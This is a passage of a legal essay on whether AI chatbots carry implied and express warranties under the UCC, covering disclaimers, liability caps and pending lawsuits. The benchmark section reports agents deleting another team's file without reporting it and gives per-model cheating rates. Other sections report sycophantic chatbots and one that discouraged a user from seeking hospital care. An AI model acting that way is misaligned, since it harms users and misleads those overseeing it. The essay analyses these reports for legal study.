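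Providers would prefer to define a chatbot's ordinary purpose as plausible conversation, because a chatbot that was wrong half the time would still be merchantable if it wrote well. Apple won a similar argument about Siri, the voice assistant it launched with the iPhone 4S in 2011. Buyers complained that Siri often misunderstood them or answered wrongly. According to Courthouse News, Judge Claudia Wilken rejected their implied warranty claim partly because they had admitted that the iPhone was "at bottom a phone". Unlike those buyers, a chatbot subscriber does not also get a working phone if the answers are useless.

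Fitbit's wristbands are a closer comparison, because people buy them for the readings. In *McLellan v. Fitbit, Inc.* (2018), in the Northern District of California, the bands allegedly misstated heart rates by up to 75 beats per minute or recorded none at all. Judge James Donato let the merchantability claim proceed because, on the alleged facts, the bands lacked even a basic degree of fitness as exercise monitors. Manatt's *Court Awake To Plaintiff's Deceptive Sleep-Tracking Claims Against Fitbit* reports that, in an earlier case about Fitbit's sleep tracking, he had rejected the devices' many other uses as a ground for dismissing a similar claim. A chatbot's tax advice is likewise no use to a taxpayer if it only sounds right.

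Requiring every answer to be correct would be too strict. By the calculation above, every provider would be in breach toward almost every regular user, although courts describe merchantability as only a minimum level of quality. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) notes that nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, though the paper is mainly about AI that fails at its basic task rather than AI that fails only in rare cases.

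A requirement that a chatbot answer correctly is workable only if it specifies an accuracy rate, and the Siri case shows how hard it is to get one. In the Northern District of California's *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2014), Judge Wilken asked the buyers whether 90 percent correct would be good enough, or 50 percent. Their complaint cited a blogger's test in which Siri carried out two of seven commands from an advertisement on the first try, but they would not say what rate they had expected, and Wilken dismissed the case. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016), two of the three judges agreed with her, but their ruling is not binding precedent.

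The third judge, Silverman, objected that no one advertises a refrigerator as "consistently" keeping food cold, because buyers take that for granted. He accepted that Apple might later show that an occasional mistake was tolerable. By then the dispute had moved from merchantability to misleading advertising, but the case suggests that a plaintiff should present an error rate, which benchmarks now make much easier to do, and a reason why that rate is too high.

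Judging a chatbot's correctness by its known uses fits the case law best. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (1995), New York's highest court considered the Bronco II, a small off-road vehicle that rolled over when its driver braked to avoid a deer. Ford's own engineer would not have recommended it to someone who mainly wanted a passenger car, but a Ford marketing manual had told sales staff to stress how well it suited commuting and city driving. The jury found that the Bronco was not defective under strict liability but that Ford had breached the implied warranty, and the driver was awarded $1.2 million. The court held that both findings could in principle be right, because the vehicle's value off the road might outweigh its risks even though it was unsafe for the everyday driving for which Ford had sold it.

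Chatbot providers may be in Ford's position. *Caveat Lector* (2024) mentions contract terms that prohibit using GPT, OpenAI's model, for legal or health advice. *Denny* suggests that such a prohibition does not settle the chatbot's ordinary purpose if the provider knows that people ask for this advice anyway and encourages them. It is less clear that knowledge alone would be enough. Titone referred to "reasonably foreseeable" uses, but he also relied on how Ford had marketed the car.

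A court would also have to decide whether one good use is enough. The House of Lords' *Hardwick Game Farm v. Suffolk Agricultural Poultry Producers Association* (1968) concerned ground-nut meal that poisoned young pheasants and partridges. Most of the judges found the meal merchantable because it could still be used in cattle feed, although they held the sellers liable on a separate promise that it suited poultry. By that reasoning, a chatbot that wrote good poems would be merchantable however bad its tax answers were. American courts have less reason to accept this, since the Code refers to ordinary "purposes" in the plural and Ford lost the Bronco case even though the vehicle was useful off the road.

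The known-uses reading does make trials harder. An error rate that is harmless for trivia may be unacceptable for medical questions, so the plaintiff would need the error rate for her own kind of question.

### Even quality and labels

The evenness condition allows the variations that the agreement permits, and the drafters added that wording because many trades tolerate substantial variation. Chatbot sellers know that answers vary, so a system would not necessarily fail the condition by answering the same question correctly for one user and wrongly for another. The condition would matter mainly if quality varied in a way no customer would expect, for instance if a provider quietly gave some subscribers a much weaker model under the same name.

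A trade can disclose its failure rate, as seed companies do. Federal law requires labels on agricultural seed to state the percentage that germinates. If the label lists 85% and 850 of 1,000 seeds sprout, the buyer has no grounds for complaint about the 150 that failed.

Chatbots carry no comparable label. The closest thing is the small notice under ChatGPT's text box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. *Caveat Lector* doubts that this does enough to prevent overreliance. If a court treated the notice as a label, every wrong answer would conform to it. The court could ask whether the notice is adequate, but the Code requires only the labeling that the agreement calls for, and providers write the agreements. A notice that gave error rates by subject, as a seed label gives a germination rate, would give users much more information. Promises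 in advertising raise separate questions about express warranties.

### What the trade accepts

The trade condition compares a chatbot with what other companies sell under the same description. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services and found none that described the quality of the service, so a court would have to compare the chatbot with other products sold as general-purpose chatbots.

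Strictly speaking, "fair average" quality applies only to fungible goods, and the comments associate it with farm produce sold in bulk. It means the middle range of quality, so a shipment may contain a fair share of poor items as long as not all of them are poor. The comments also say that courts should read this condition together with the trade condition.

Tests of chatbots working as agents show how a standard based on the trade average would work in practice. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

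OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's figures for three other models were 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

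These are eight of the twenty models tested, including the best and the worst, so they only illustrate the problem. Their mean cheating rate is 18.8% and their median about 6%. Two very high rates pull the mean up, so Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheats slightly less often than the mean but about three times as often as the median. Its maker's liability could depend on which average an expert witness chose.

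On either measure, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail. Gemini 4 Neon would probably pass, since it is well below the mean and not far above the median. Yet a customer who gave it 100 such tasks should expect it to cheat on about eight of them, and few people would keep a bookkeeper who cheated that often. The Code gives a court some room to reject it, because goods must pass "without objection" in the trade and customers may well object to an average product. Google could reply that Flash is its faster, cheaper line and that a low price implies lower quality, which is a fair excuse for knowing less but hardly for deleting a colleague's files.

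### Faults that every provider shares

Comparing a chatbot with the trade average can't reveal a fault that all sellers share. If every provider's chatbot flatters its users to about the same degree, each one passes the trade condition. Each one also passes if the ordinary purpose is plausible conversation, because the replies are fluent. A test of factual accuracy may also miss the flattery, since a reply such as "what a remarkable insight" contains no fact to check.

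But goods must also be fit for their ordinary purposes, and that condition does not depend on what competitors sell. The driver in *Denny* presented evidence that small utility vehicles, and the Bronco II in particular, rolled over more often than ordinary passenger cars. Ford could not excuse the Bronco by pointing to other vehicles of the same type. Titone also held that a buyer claiming breach of warranty need not show that a safer design was feasible, only that the product was not minimally safe for its expected use. People commonly use chatbots to test ideas and talk through their troubles. A chatbot that endorses whatever the user believes is unfit for testing ideas and, for some users, unsafe for talking through troubles. So sycophancy can make a fluent chatbot unmerchantable, at least when it is severe.

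Massachusetts reaches a similar result through warranty law, which does much of what strict product liability does elsewhere. Its courts apply the newer Restatement's test of a reasonable alternative design, which Justice Wolohojian quotes in *Main v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*. Under this approach, juries have found products unmerchantable even though they were normal for their trade. In *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co.* (2013), Justice Gants described a jury's finding that the design of Newport cigarettes breached the warranty of merchantability. In a later case, reproduced in the *PM USA Application for Extension Appendix* (2026), a jury found that Philip Morris had breached the warranty by failing to make or sell safer cigarettes, such as ones with very little nicotine.

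A table saw case shows how new technology can raise the standard. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc* summarizes the claim of a man injured by a saw. In 2000 his expert witness had shown the manufacturer a mechanism that retracts the blade when it touches flesh, and in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer. If a company demonstrates a chatbot that flatters users much less and is still useful, plaintiffs in Massachusetts can cite it as an alternative design, and plaintiffs elsewhere can argue that the trade's standard has risen. Providers can't easily claim that sycophancy is impossible to measure, because Gray Swan already runs a benchmark for it, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%.

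The standard can also stay low if buyers expect little. Under the commentary to section 402A, ordinary "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking is harmful, since buyers knew what to expect. That commentary is about tort, but the warranty test in *Denny* also depends on buyers' expectations. If people come to assume that all chatbots flatter them, a court may conclude that the provider never promised anything better.

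### The tax credit and the delusion

The subscriber has a weak claim for her $3,000 if her only evidence is her own conversation with the chatbot. A chatbot that is right 995 times out of 1,000 could also have given her one wrong answer, and most courts would probably call that chatbot merchantable.

Her better complaint would be that the chatbot guesses. Tax questions are an obvious use of a chatbot, competent advisers admit when they do not know, and the benchmark shows that some models guess far less than others. If hers guessed on most of the tax questions it could not answer, an expert could testify that it fell below what the trade now achieves. The provider would reply that it told her in the notice to check. According to the comments, if a buyer's examination should have revealed the defect, what she did afterward can count against her on causation. But an ordinary user has little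 reason to suspect a confident answer about a tax credit.

Her claim for the hospital treatment is stronger. The flattery continued through weeks of replies, so it looks more like a systemic defect than an isolated error, and she does not have to prove any particular sentence false. In New York she could argue that the chatbot was not minimally safe for long personal conversations, a use the provider could easily foresee. In Massachusetts she would also have to show that a less sycophantic design was reasonable.

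Causation would be the hardest part. She must prove that the breach was the proximate cause of her illness, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the seller responsible. The provider may show that something else caused it, and would look for earlier symptoms, stress or drug use. She would need her full chat history and a psychiatrist who could explain how the replies had changed the course of her illness.

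## When does a provider promise that a chatbot suits a particular purpose?

A chatbot can be merchantable and still be wrong for the job a particular buyer needs done. If Article 2 applies to chatbots, the implied warranty of fitness (section 2-315) or an express warranty (section 2-313) may help that buyer. Both depend on what the buyer and the seller tell each other. Chatbot users explain their needs at length, but usually after they have subscribed, and usually in chats that no employee is monitoring.

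### A purpose of the buyer's own

The warranty of fitness requires that the seller have reason to know, at the time of contracting, the buyer's particular purpose and that she is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to select or furnish suitable goods. She must also actually rely on it. *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose* (Brain, 2020) traces the rule to *Jones v. Bright* (1829), an English case about copper plates for a ship's hull. An acquaintance told the sellers what the copper was for, and one of them answered, "we will supply him well". The copper lasted four months instead of the usual four or five years. The jury blamed a defect in the metal but could not say what had caused it, and the court held the sellers liable.

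The official comments use shoes to distinguish a particular purpose from an ordinary one. People generally buy shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. This distinction works badly for general-purpose chatbots. People use them for almost everything, so almost any purpose a buyer mentions is also an ordinary one.

Courts disagree about whether a buyer whose purpose is the usual one can claim a breach of the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. In 1990, the Arkansas Supreme Court heard a claim from a buyer whose pulpwood trailers did not haul pulpwood well. It held that the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness merge when the buyer's purpose is the usual one. In 2014, a federal court in New Jersey rejected a photography business's fitness claim over a professional printer that did not work on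 its premises, because printing photographs was the machine's ordinary use. Under the New Jersey approach, the subscriber's question about a tax credit belongs under merchantability. A hospital pharmacist who needs a chatbot to check doses for premature babies would have a stronger argument that the purpose is particular.

### Does telling the chatbot tell the company?

A seller can have "reason to know" a fact without actually knowing it. Under the Code's general definitions, an organization has notice of a fact from the time reasonable routines for passing on significant information would have brought it to the person handling the deal. But no person handles a chatbot subscription, since one piece of software takes the payment and another receives the messages. A provider can argue that no reasonable routine requires its billing system to analyze conversations. The user can reply that the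 company invited her to describe her needs to its software, and should be treated as knowing at least what a shop clerk would have known after the same conversation.

OpenAI and the insurer Nippon Life are arguing about a similar question in a federal court in Chicago. According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. According to Kalish's summary of the allegations in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed. She then dismissed her lawyers and allegedly used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, one of them with an invented citation.

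Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement contract, abuse of the legal process and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent such claims require. Nippon Life answered that the defendant is OpenAI, not the chatbot, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors them. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026.

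OpenAI could win this argument and still have "reason to know" under section 2-315. Interference with a contract requires knowledge of the contract and an intention to make someone break it, while the fitness warranty requires no intention. But monitoring is only moderately good evidence that OpenAI has reason to know a user's purpose. A filter that looks for dangerous or prohibited messages does not necessarily record why a person uses the product. A chatbot's memory feature is better evidence because its whole function is to retain facts about what users want and need for use in later answers.

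### Purposes that come up after the sale

The phrase "at the time of contracting" is a bigger obstacle. If someone subscribes in January and first mentions her taxes in June, she has told the provider about that purpose too late.

Tech Justice Law filed its *Complaint* for Scott Winters, a pastor, in a California state court on July 21, 2026. It alleges that he started using ChatGPT in June 2024, was asking about his own symptoms by that October, and did not buy a paid plan until June 2025. The memory feature kept notes about him, including that he was "navigating complex health challenges". If it made notes like that before he paid, OpenAI's systems held a written record of his purpose when he became a paying customer.

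That same month, dizzy spells began to keep Winters in his recliner. He alleges that the chatbot diagnosed a nervous system disorder, praised him for staying in the chair and discouraged him from going to the hospital. On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors thought his immobility had caused them. OpenAI can point out that the chatbot told him early on to see a doctor and that a notice warned him to check important information. Winters alleges that the reminders became rarer as he used the chatbot more.

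A user who never upgrades could argue that each monthly renewal is a new contract, so the provider has reason to know everything she said before the latest payment. Either side can end the arrangement in any month, and the price and terms can change. Courts have often treated a renewed insurance policy as a new contract. On the other hand, the user agreed once to a subscription that continues until she cancels it, and neither side decides anything on the renewal date. Treating the subscription as one continuing contract seems more natural when payment is automatic, but the user's view is arguable, particularly if the provider changes its terms and tells users that continuing to pay means accepting them.

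Even if courts accept the renewal argument, it covers only losses after the renewal. It would not help the subscriber with her $3,000 if she first mentioned the tax credit in the conversation that misled her. It could help with the delusion, because she talked to the chatbot for weeks and a payment date may well have fallen during that time. Businesses that pay by the amount of text have a more promising argument, since they often state their purpose in the request they are paying for. The provider would answer that the contract is the general agreement the business accepted at the start.

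### Whose skill is the user relying on?

According to the official comments, a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller's judgment. This describes many people who sign up for ChatGPT because they have heard of it. The comments add that a brand name alone does not rule out reliance if the seller recommended the product as adequate for the buyer's purpose. A provider also makes its own selection when its software routes a question to one of several models.

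In the Nippon Life case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (quoted in The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). That may be a good answer to a claim about practicing law, but it would be a poor one under section 2-315, where the seller's skill matters rather than the product's. For example, a shop can be liable for recommending the wrong climbing boots.

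OpenAI's other point is stronger. Its users agree not to treat the chatbot's answers as a substitute for professional advice, which suggests that the company had no reason to expect that they would. But in the same filing it praised ChatGPT as a research aid that "advances access to justice in courts", referring to people without a lawyer. Kalish accuses the company of wanting the benefit of two incompatible positions.

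The usage policies, which OpenAI changed on October 29, 2025, are also less clear than they look. Nippon Life says that they now prohibit tailored legal advice and that nothing did before. Winters describes a similar change for medical advice, but says the earlier policy already prohibited people from using ChatGPT to give such advice to others. On either account, the rule about advice for oneself came after Winters's embolism.

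Winters seems to have relied on the chatbot. He told it that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, and he stayed at home. OpenAI could use the same fact to argue that his reliance was unreasonable, although section 2-315 does not expressly require reliance to be reasonable.

### The case for abolishing the warranty of fitness

Brain thinks legislatures should repeal section 2-315 because the cases it covers are really cases of express warranty. He imagines a diver buying a watch. In one version, the shop owner says the watch is watertight down to 200 feet, and the diver replies that this is just what she needs. In the other, the diver says she needs a watch that is watertight to 200 feet, and the owner recommends the same one. Under the law, the first conversation creates an express warranty and the second creates only an implied warranty of fitness. Brain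 calls the distinction "nonsense", since the owner promises the diver the same thing in both.

The distinction between a warranty of fitness and an express warranty matters because a seller can exclude a warranty of fitness with general wording in a form, while wording that contradicts an express warranty usually has no effect. In a New York case from 1965, a dry cleaner asked a heating company for a heater that would run on steam from its existing boiler. The company inspected the premises and recommended a unit that turned out to be unsuitable. The court would have found a breach of the fitness warranty, but a disclaimer in the written contract defeated the claim.

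Repeal would also end the confusion between ordinary and particular purposes. In *Schenck v. Pelkey* (1978), an accident on a swimming pool slide had left a man quadriplegic. He lost at trial after the judge gave the jury the test for fitness instead of the test for merchantability, and Connecticut's highest court reversed the decision.

Timing is another reason chatbot users would probably gain from Brain's proposal. Under section 2-315, only the moment of contracting matters, but under the official comments, an assurance given after the sale can become an express warranty by modifying the contract. The main objection is that the existing rule also protects buyers who never state their purpose, if the seller should have worked it out, and it is hard to call a warranty express when neither side has said anything.

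### Advertisements, demonstrations and names

Under section 2-313, a seller can create an express warranty through a factual statement, a promise, a description of the goods, or a sample or model, if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to intend a warranty, but opinion or praise does not create one.

Statements about safety can count as fact even when they sound like salesmanship. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the packaging of a device for practicing golf swings called it "completely safe" and said that the ball would not hit the player. The ball hit a 13-year-old boy in the head, and the California Supreme Court held that the sellers were bound by those statements.

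A product's name can be a description, but most chatbot names commit the provider to little. "Assistant" implies that the product helps, but not how well. "ChatGPT Health" indicates a subject, not a level of accuracy. A name would commit the provider to more if it referred to a specific result, such as a completed tax return.

Demonstrations are harder to classify. If a company shows its chatbot correctly explaining a blood test, a buyer can argue that the demonstration served as a model of the product, so the chatbot she receives must perform as well. The company will say it showed what the chatbot can do, not what it always does. Apple's customers had this problem in the Siri case, where they would not say what success rate they had expected. Express warranty law rewards vague advertising, because a provider that publishes an error rate gives buyers something definite to enforce.

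OpenAI's statements about health range from vague to specific. Winters's lawyers quote its prediction that "improving human health" will be one of the "defining impacts" of advanced AI, which is plainly opinion. Its claim that models like GPT-4o, which Winters used, "can widen access to health-related information" is closer to fact, but it could be true of a chatbot that is often wrong. The most specific statement they quote is about safety. OpenAI said the system "won't provide an answer, even if it theoretically could" when a reply would risk spreading disinformation and harm. A court could test that against the chat records, as the California court tested the claim about the golf ball.

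In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which it said was meant "to support, not replace, medical care". A user could argue that the product does replace medical care when it tells someone with an emergency to stay at home, although the words look like a limit on what OpenAI was promising. The complaint cites a study that tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The product missed more than half of the emergencies. This would be good evidence of a breach if OpenAI had promised that the product would recognize emergencies, but a promise to "support" care does not clearly go that far. OpenAI would add that it had told users in the same sentence that they still needed a doctor.

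Winters cannot rely on the launch, because his embolism happened six months earlier. He would have difficulty connecting the older statements with his purchase. Some courts require proof that the buyer relied on the statement. Others, including courts in Alabama and Virginia, do not, and Brain cites *Hauter* for the view that the seller has to prove the buyer did not rely on it. Few subscribers read a developer's safety documents before they pay, so the choice among these rules could decide a case. State officials do not have to link a statement to one person's purchase. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is among several that challenge how OpenAI presents ChatGPT.

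### Promises the chatbot makes itself

Companies have also sometimes been held responsible for what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's small claims tribunal rejected this, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

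In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not a breach of warranty, and its decision does not bind other courts. More importantly, the chatbot was describing what Air Canada itself was selling. The airline set the refund policy and could easily have checked the answer, so the case does not extend to every wrong answer from ChatGPT. Section 2-313 covers only statements that relate to the goods. When the subscriber's chatbot misstates the tax rules, the statement is about the tax rules rather than the chatbot, so it is not an express warranty, although it may be evidence that the provider has broken some other promise.

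A case in which a chatbot describes its own abilities is closer to *Moffatt*. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports one such case, brought by the owner of a bridal design business. She bought a premium subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. ChatGPT wrote confidentiality agreements that she sent to manufacturers and now alleges were incomplete or inconsistent. In a conversation that ran from midnight until 5 a.m., she questioned its truthfulness and asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It produced what it called a binding electronic signature.

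If that promise bound OpenAI, the company would have given a remarkably broad warranty that its chatbot tells the truth. The federal law on electronic signatures allows software to form a contract, but only if its actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. An agent normally cannot create its own authority, so the owner argues that OpenAI made ChatGPT appear authoritative by having it speak in the first person. This seems a weak basis for a signature that she requested herself during an argument about whether the chatbot was truthful. Her case would be stronger if OpenAI had advertised that ChatGPT could make commitments on its behalf.

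### Why the lawsuits leave warranty out

None of the three suits appears to include a warranty claim. Nippon Life bought nothing from OpenAI and complains about what someone else did with the product. Winters brings eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and invasion of privacy. One of the eight is against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The business owner's suit, *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed on July 7, 2026, alleges misrepresentation, failure to warn, violations of the California and Colorado consumer protection statutes, and breach of the contract that the chatbot "signed".

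It makes sense for Winters to leave out a warranty claim. He suffered a physical injury, so he can sue in tort, which allows the punitive damages he is asking for. A warranty claim ordinarily does not. He also does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a good or overcome the disclaimers in OpenAI's terms.

The bridal designer had more reason to try a warranty claim, because her losses are financial and product liability ordinarily excludes those. She says that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as able to give reliable advice and draft usable documents, the kind of statement section 2-313 covers. She alleged misrepresentation instead, which avoids the dispute over whether ChatGPT counts as goods but requires her to prove that OpenAI was at least careless about whether its statements were true. Under an express warranty, she would only have to show that the documents were not usable. Either way, she will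 have to put a figure on her loss, which she describes only as "commercial risk and delay" in the parts of her complaint that the Daily Journal quotes.

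## Do "as is" terms and liability caps hold?

A subscriber who could prove a breach of warranty would still have to overcome the contract terms she accepted when she signed up. Chatbot providers disclaim warranties wherever they can, and the large American ones also cap their liability.

### What users accept

*Terms of (Ab)Use* examines the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, collected in November 2025, from an EU consumer's point of view. Two researchers answered 59 questions about each service. In 57 cases only one of them reported an answer, and in 29 their answers conflicted, which suggests the terms are hard to read even for researchers.

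None of the six companies promised accuracy, performance or stability. According to the researchers, all six disclaimed warranties, reserved the right to change the service without notice and made users solely responsible for what the chatbot produces. Paying customers got the same terms as free users.

The finding fits the American terms well. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) all offer the service "as is" and limit the company's total liability:

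| | Cap (whichever is greater) | After a year at $20 a month | Free user | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100 | $240 | $100 | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims court |
| Anthropic | 6 months' fees or $100 | $120 | $100 | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200 | $240 | $200 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |

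After a year of payments, these caps would limit the subscriber's recovery to between 4% and 8% of the $3,000 she lost on the tax credit. OpenAI's cap would cover the whole loss only if she were paying $250 a month.

She might get even less, because all three companies also exclude consequential losses, meaning losses that follow from using a faulty product, such as the missed tax credit. Her direct loss, the shortfall in the product's own value, is only about two cents for one worthless answer if she asks 1,000 questions a month. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, as far as the law allows. Google is the most generous on gross negligence and willful misconduct, for which it does not limit its liability.

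### Different terms for Europeans

The finding is less secure for Europe. The researchers' summary table marks all six companies as disclaiming warranties, but elsewhere they say that Google does not use "as is" wording. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also have no general "as is" clause for consumers. OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care", lets them sue in their local courts and applies its $100 cap only to business use. It also acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have a legal guarantee. OpenAI made these commitments in February 2024, well before the researchers collected the terms, so the researchers may have found the disclaimer in another document that OpenAI links to.

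Google and Anthropic also give Europeans better terms. The French version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2024) set out consumers' legal guarantee at length and capped liability only toward businesses. Google replaced its terms in July 2026 and added disclaimers about AI outputs, but only for users outside the European Economic Area, according to its email to them, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026). The British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps the words "as is" and a cap of six months' fees or £100, but these limits don't apply to death or injury caused by negligence, or to a paying subscriber's right to a service of satisfactory quality. The companies have little choice, because European consumer law mostly forbids them to contract out of its quality rules.

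European consumers can also challenge a disclaimer under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive. Under Article 3(1), a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, and *Terms of (Ab)Use* applies three of its entries to chatbots. An "as is" clause closely fits the entry on excluding a consumer's rights when the company performs badly. The entry on changing a service without a valid reason is a looser fit, since companies can usually cite security or improvements. The third entry, on giving the company the sole right to decide whether its service meets the contract, is a stretch, because the paper infers that right from the lack of any quality standard, not from a clause that grants it. The paper's firmest verdict is that DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese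 law, wherever the user lives, is unfair.

### Did the user agree at all?

American users have no such directive, so their first argument is usually that they never accepted the terms. For a website, courts generally require a reasonably conspicuous notice and some action that clearly shows agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to bind users to terms that the company had linked in tiny gray type. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), another appeals court enforced Uber's terms because the link was easy to see on an uncluttered registration screen. A subscriber who enters her card details next to a clear link has probably agreed to the terms, even if she didn't read them.

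People who use a chatbot without an account have a better argument that its terms don't bind them. Google says people accept its terms by using its services, even if they aren't signed in, but courts have often refused to find a contract when nothing drew the visitor's attention to the terms. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, which matters for OpenAI because it accepts users from age 13.

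### When "as is" removes a warranty

Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller exclude the implied warranty of merchantability by naming it conspicuously. A phrase such as "as is" can exclude both merchantability and fitness. Wording is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it, for instance because it is in capitals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all name both warranties, in capitals, in their American terms.

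Fortnow and Kim object that a bold disclaimer on a one-page paper contract is much easier to notice than the same words behind a link. They also cite a California federal court's ruling that a disclaimer binds a consumer only if the seller made it available before the sale. A link on the sign-up page probably meets that requirement.

An "as is" clause does not normally cancel an express warranty, but a merger clause, which says the written terms are the entire agreement, may stop the user from proving one. OpenAI and Anthropic both include a merger clause in their terms, so a court may refuse to consider promises made elsewhere. In *Carrigg v. General R.V. Center* (2019), which Fortnow and Kim cite, a federal court in Michigan relied on such a clause to reject a claim over warranties that did not appear in the written contract. Someone who subscribed to a chatbot because of a demonstration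 could lose for the same reason.

Massachusetts and Maryland protect consumers more strongly by making disclaimers of the implied warranties unenforceable against them. This protection is especially valuable in Massachusetts, where warranty law also covers unsafe designs.

California's Song-Beverly Act probably doesn't cover a website subscription, because it applies to consumer goods sold at retail in California. If it did apply, the three providers' disclaimers would probably fail. The Act permits "as is" sales only with a conspicuous notice attached to the goods, which must tell the buyer that the goods are sold "as is", that she bears the whole risk of their quality, and that she will pay for any repairs. None of the providers' disclaimers mentions repairs.

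All three companies choose California law for their American users, and Anthropic also has them waive claims under the laws of other places. A Massachusetts court might not enforce these terms, because courts often disregard a choice of law that would deprive residents of an important protection under their home state's law. OpenAI and Anthropic concede that some of their terms may not apply everywhere.

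Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product may not disclaim the implied warranties. But the Act defines a consumer product as tangible personal property, which excludes a chatbot on a website, and chatbot providers give no written warranty in any case. Phone makers usually give one, so they cannot sell a phone "as is" even if it contains a chatbot, although they may limit how long the implied warranties last.

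### When a cap fails

A cap matters only if the disclaimer leaves some liability in place. Section 2-719 of the Code lets sellers limit the buyer's remedies, but if an exclusive remedy "fails of its essential purpose", as when a seller promises only to repair a car and then can't fix it, the buyer regains the Code's usual remedies. This argument fits chatbots poorly, because providers promise no repairs and a subscriber can still recover up to $240 under a $240 cap. The subscriber could point to the official comments, which require at least a minimum adequate remedy. But the section also lets sellers exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable.

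A term is unconscionable if it is grossly one-sided and the weaker party had no meaningful choice. California courts weigh the two elements together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weak evidence of the other. Lack of choice is fairly easy to prove because users can't negotiate a chatbot's terms. One-sidedness is harder to prove because companies often accept similar liability caps in contracts with each other.

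In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in bidding software led a contractor to bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had fixed it for some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced a license that limited the contractor's recovery to the fee it had paid. A consumer would get more sympathy than a construction firm, but the missed tax credit is also money lost by trusting a wrong answer from software.

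Section 2-719 reverses the presumption for physical injury. It treats a limit on consequential damages for injury from consumer goods as unconscionable unless the seller can justify it. If the chatbot is a good, the provider would struggle to apply its cap to the subscriber's hospital treatment, though it might argue that a delusion is not an injury to the person.

California has another limit, which also applies to services. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's highest court held that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury. Companies can still cap their liability for an ordinary breach of contract, so the ruling would not help a user harmed by an unintentional error about taxes.

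### Arbitration

OpenAI requires most disputes to go to private arbitration and bans class actions. A class-action ban can protect a company better than a liability cap, because few people will pursue a small loss alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule against class-action bans in consumer contracts.

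A $3,000 loss is large enough for a user to pursue alone. OpenAI lets users bring individual claims in small claims court. In California, that court hears claims by individuals of up to $12,500 and does not require a lawyer. The provider could still invoke its liability cap there.

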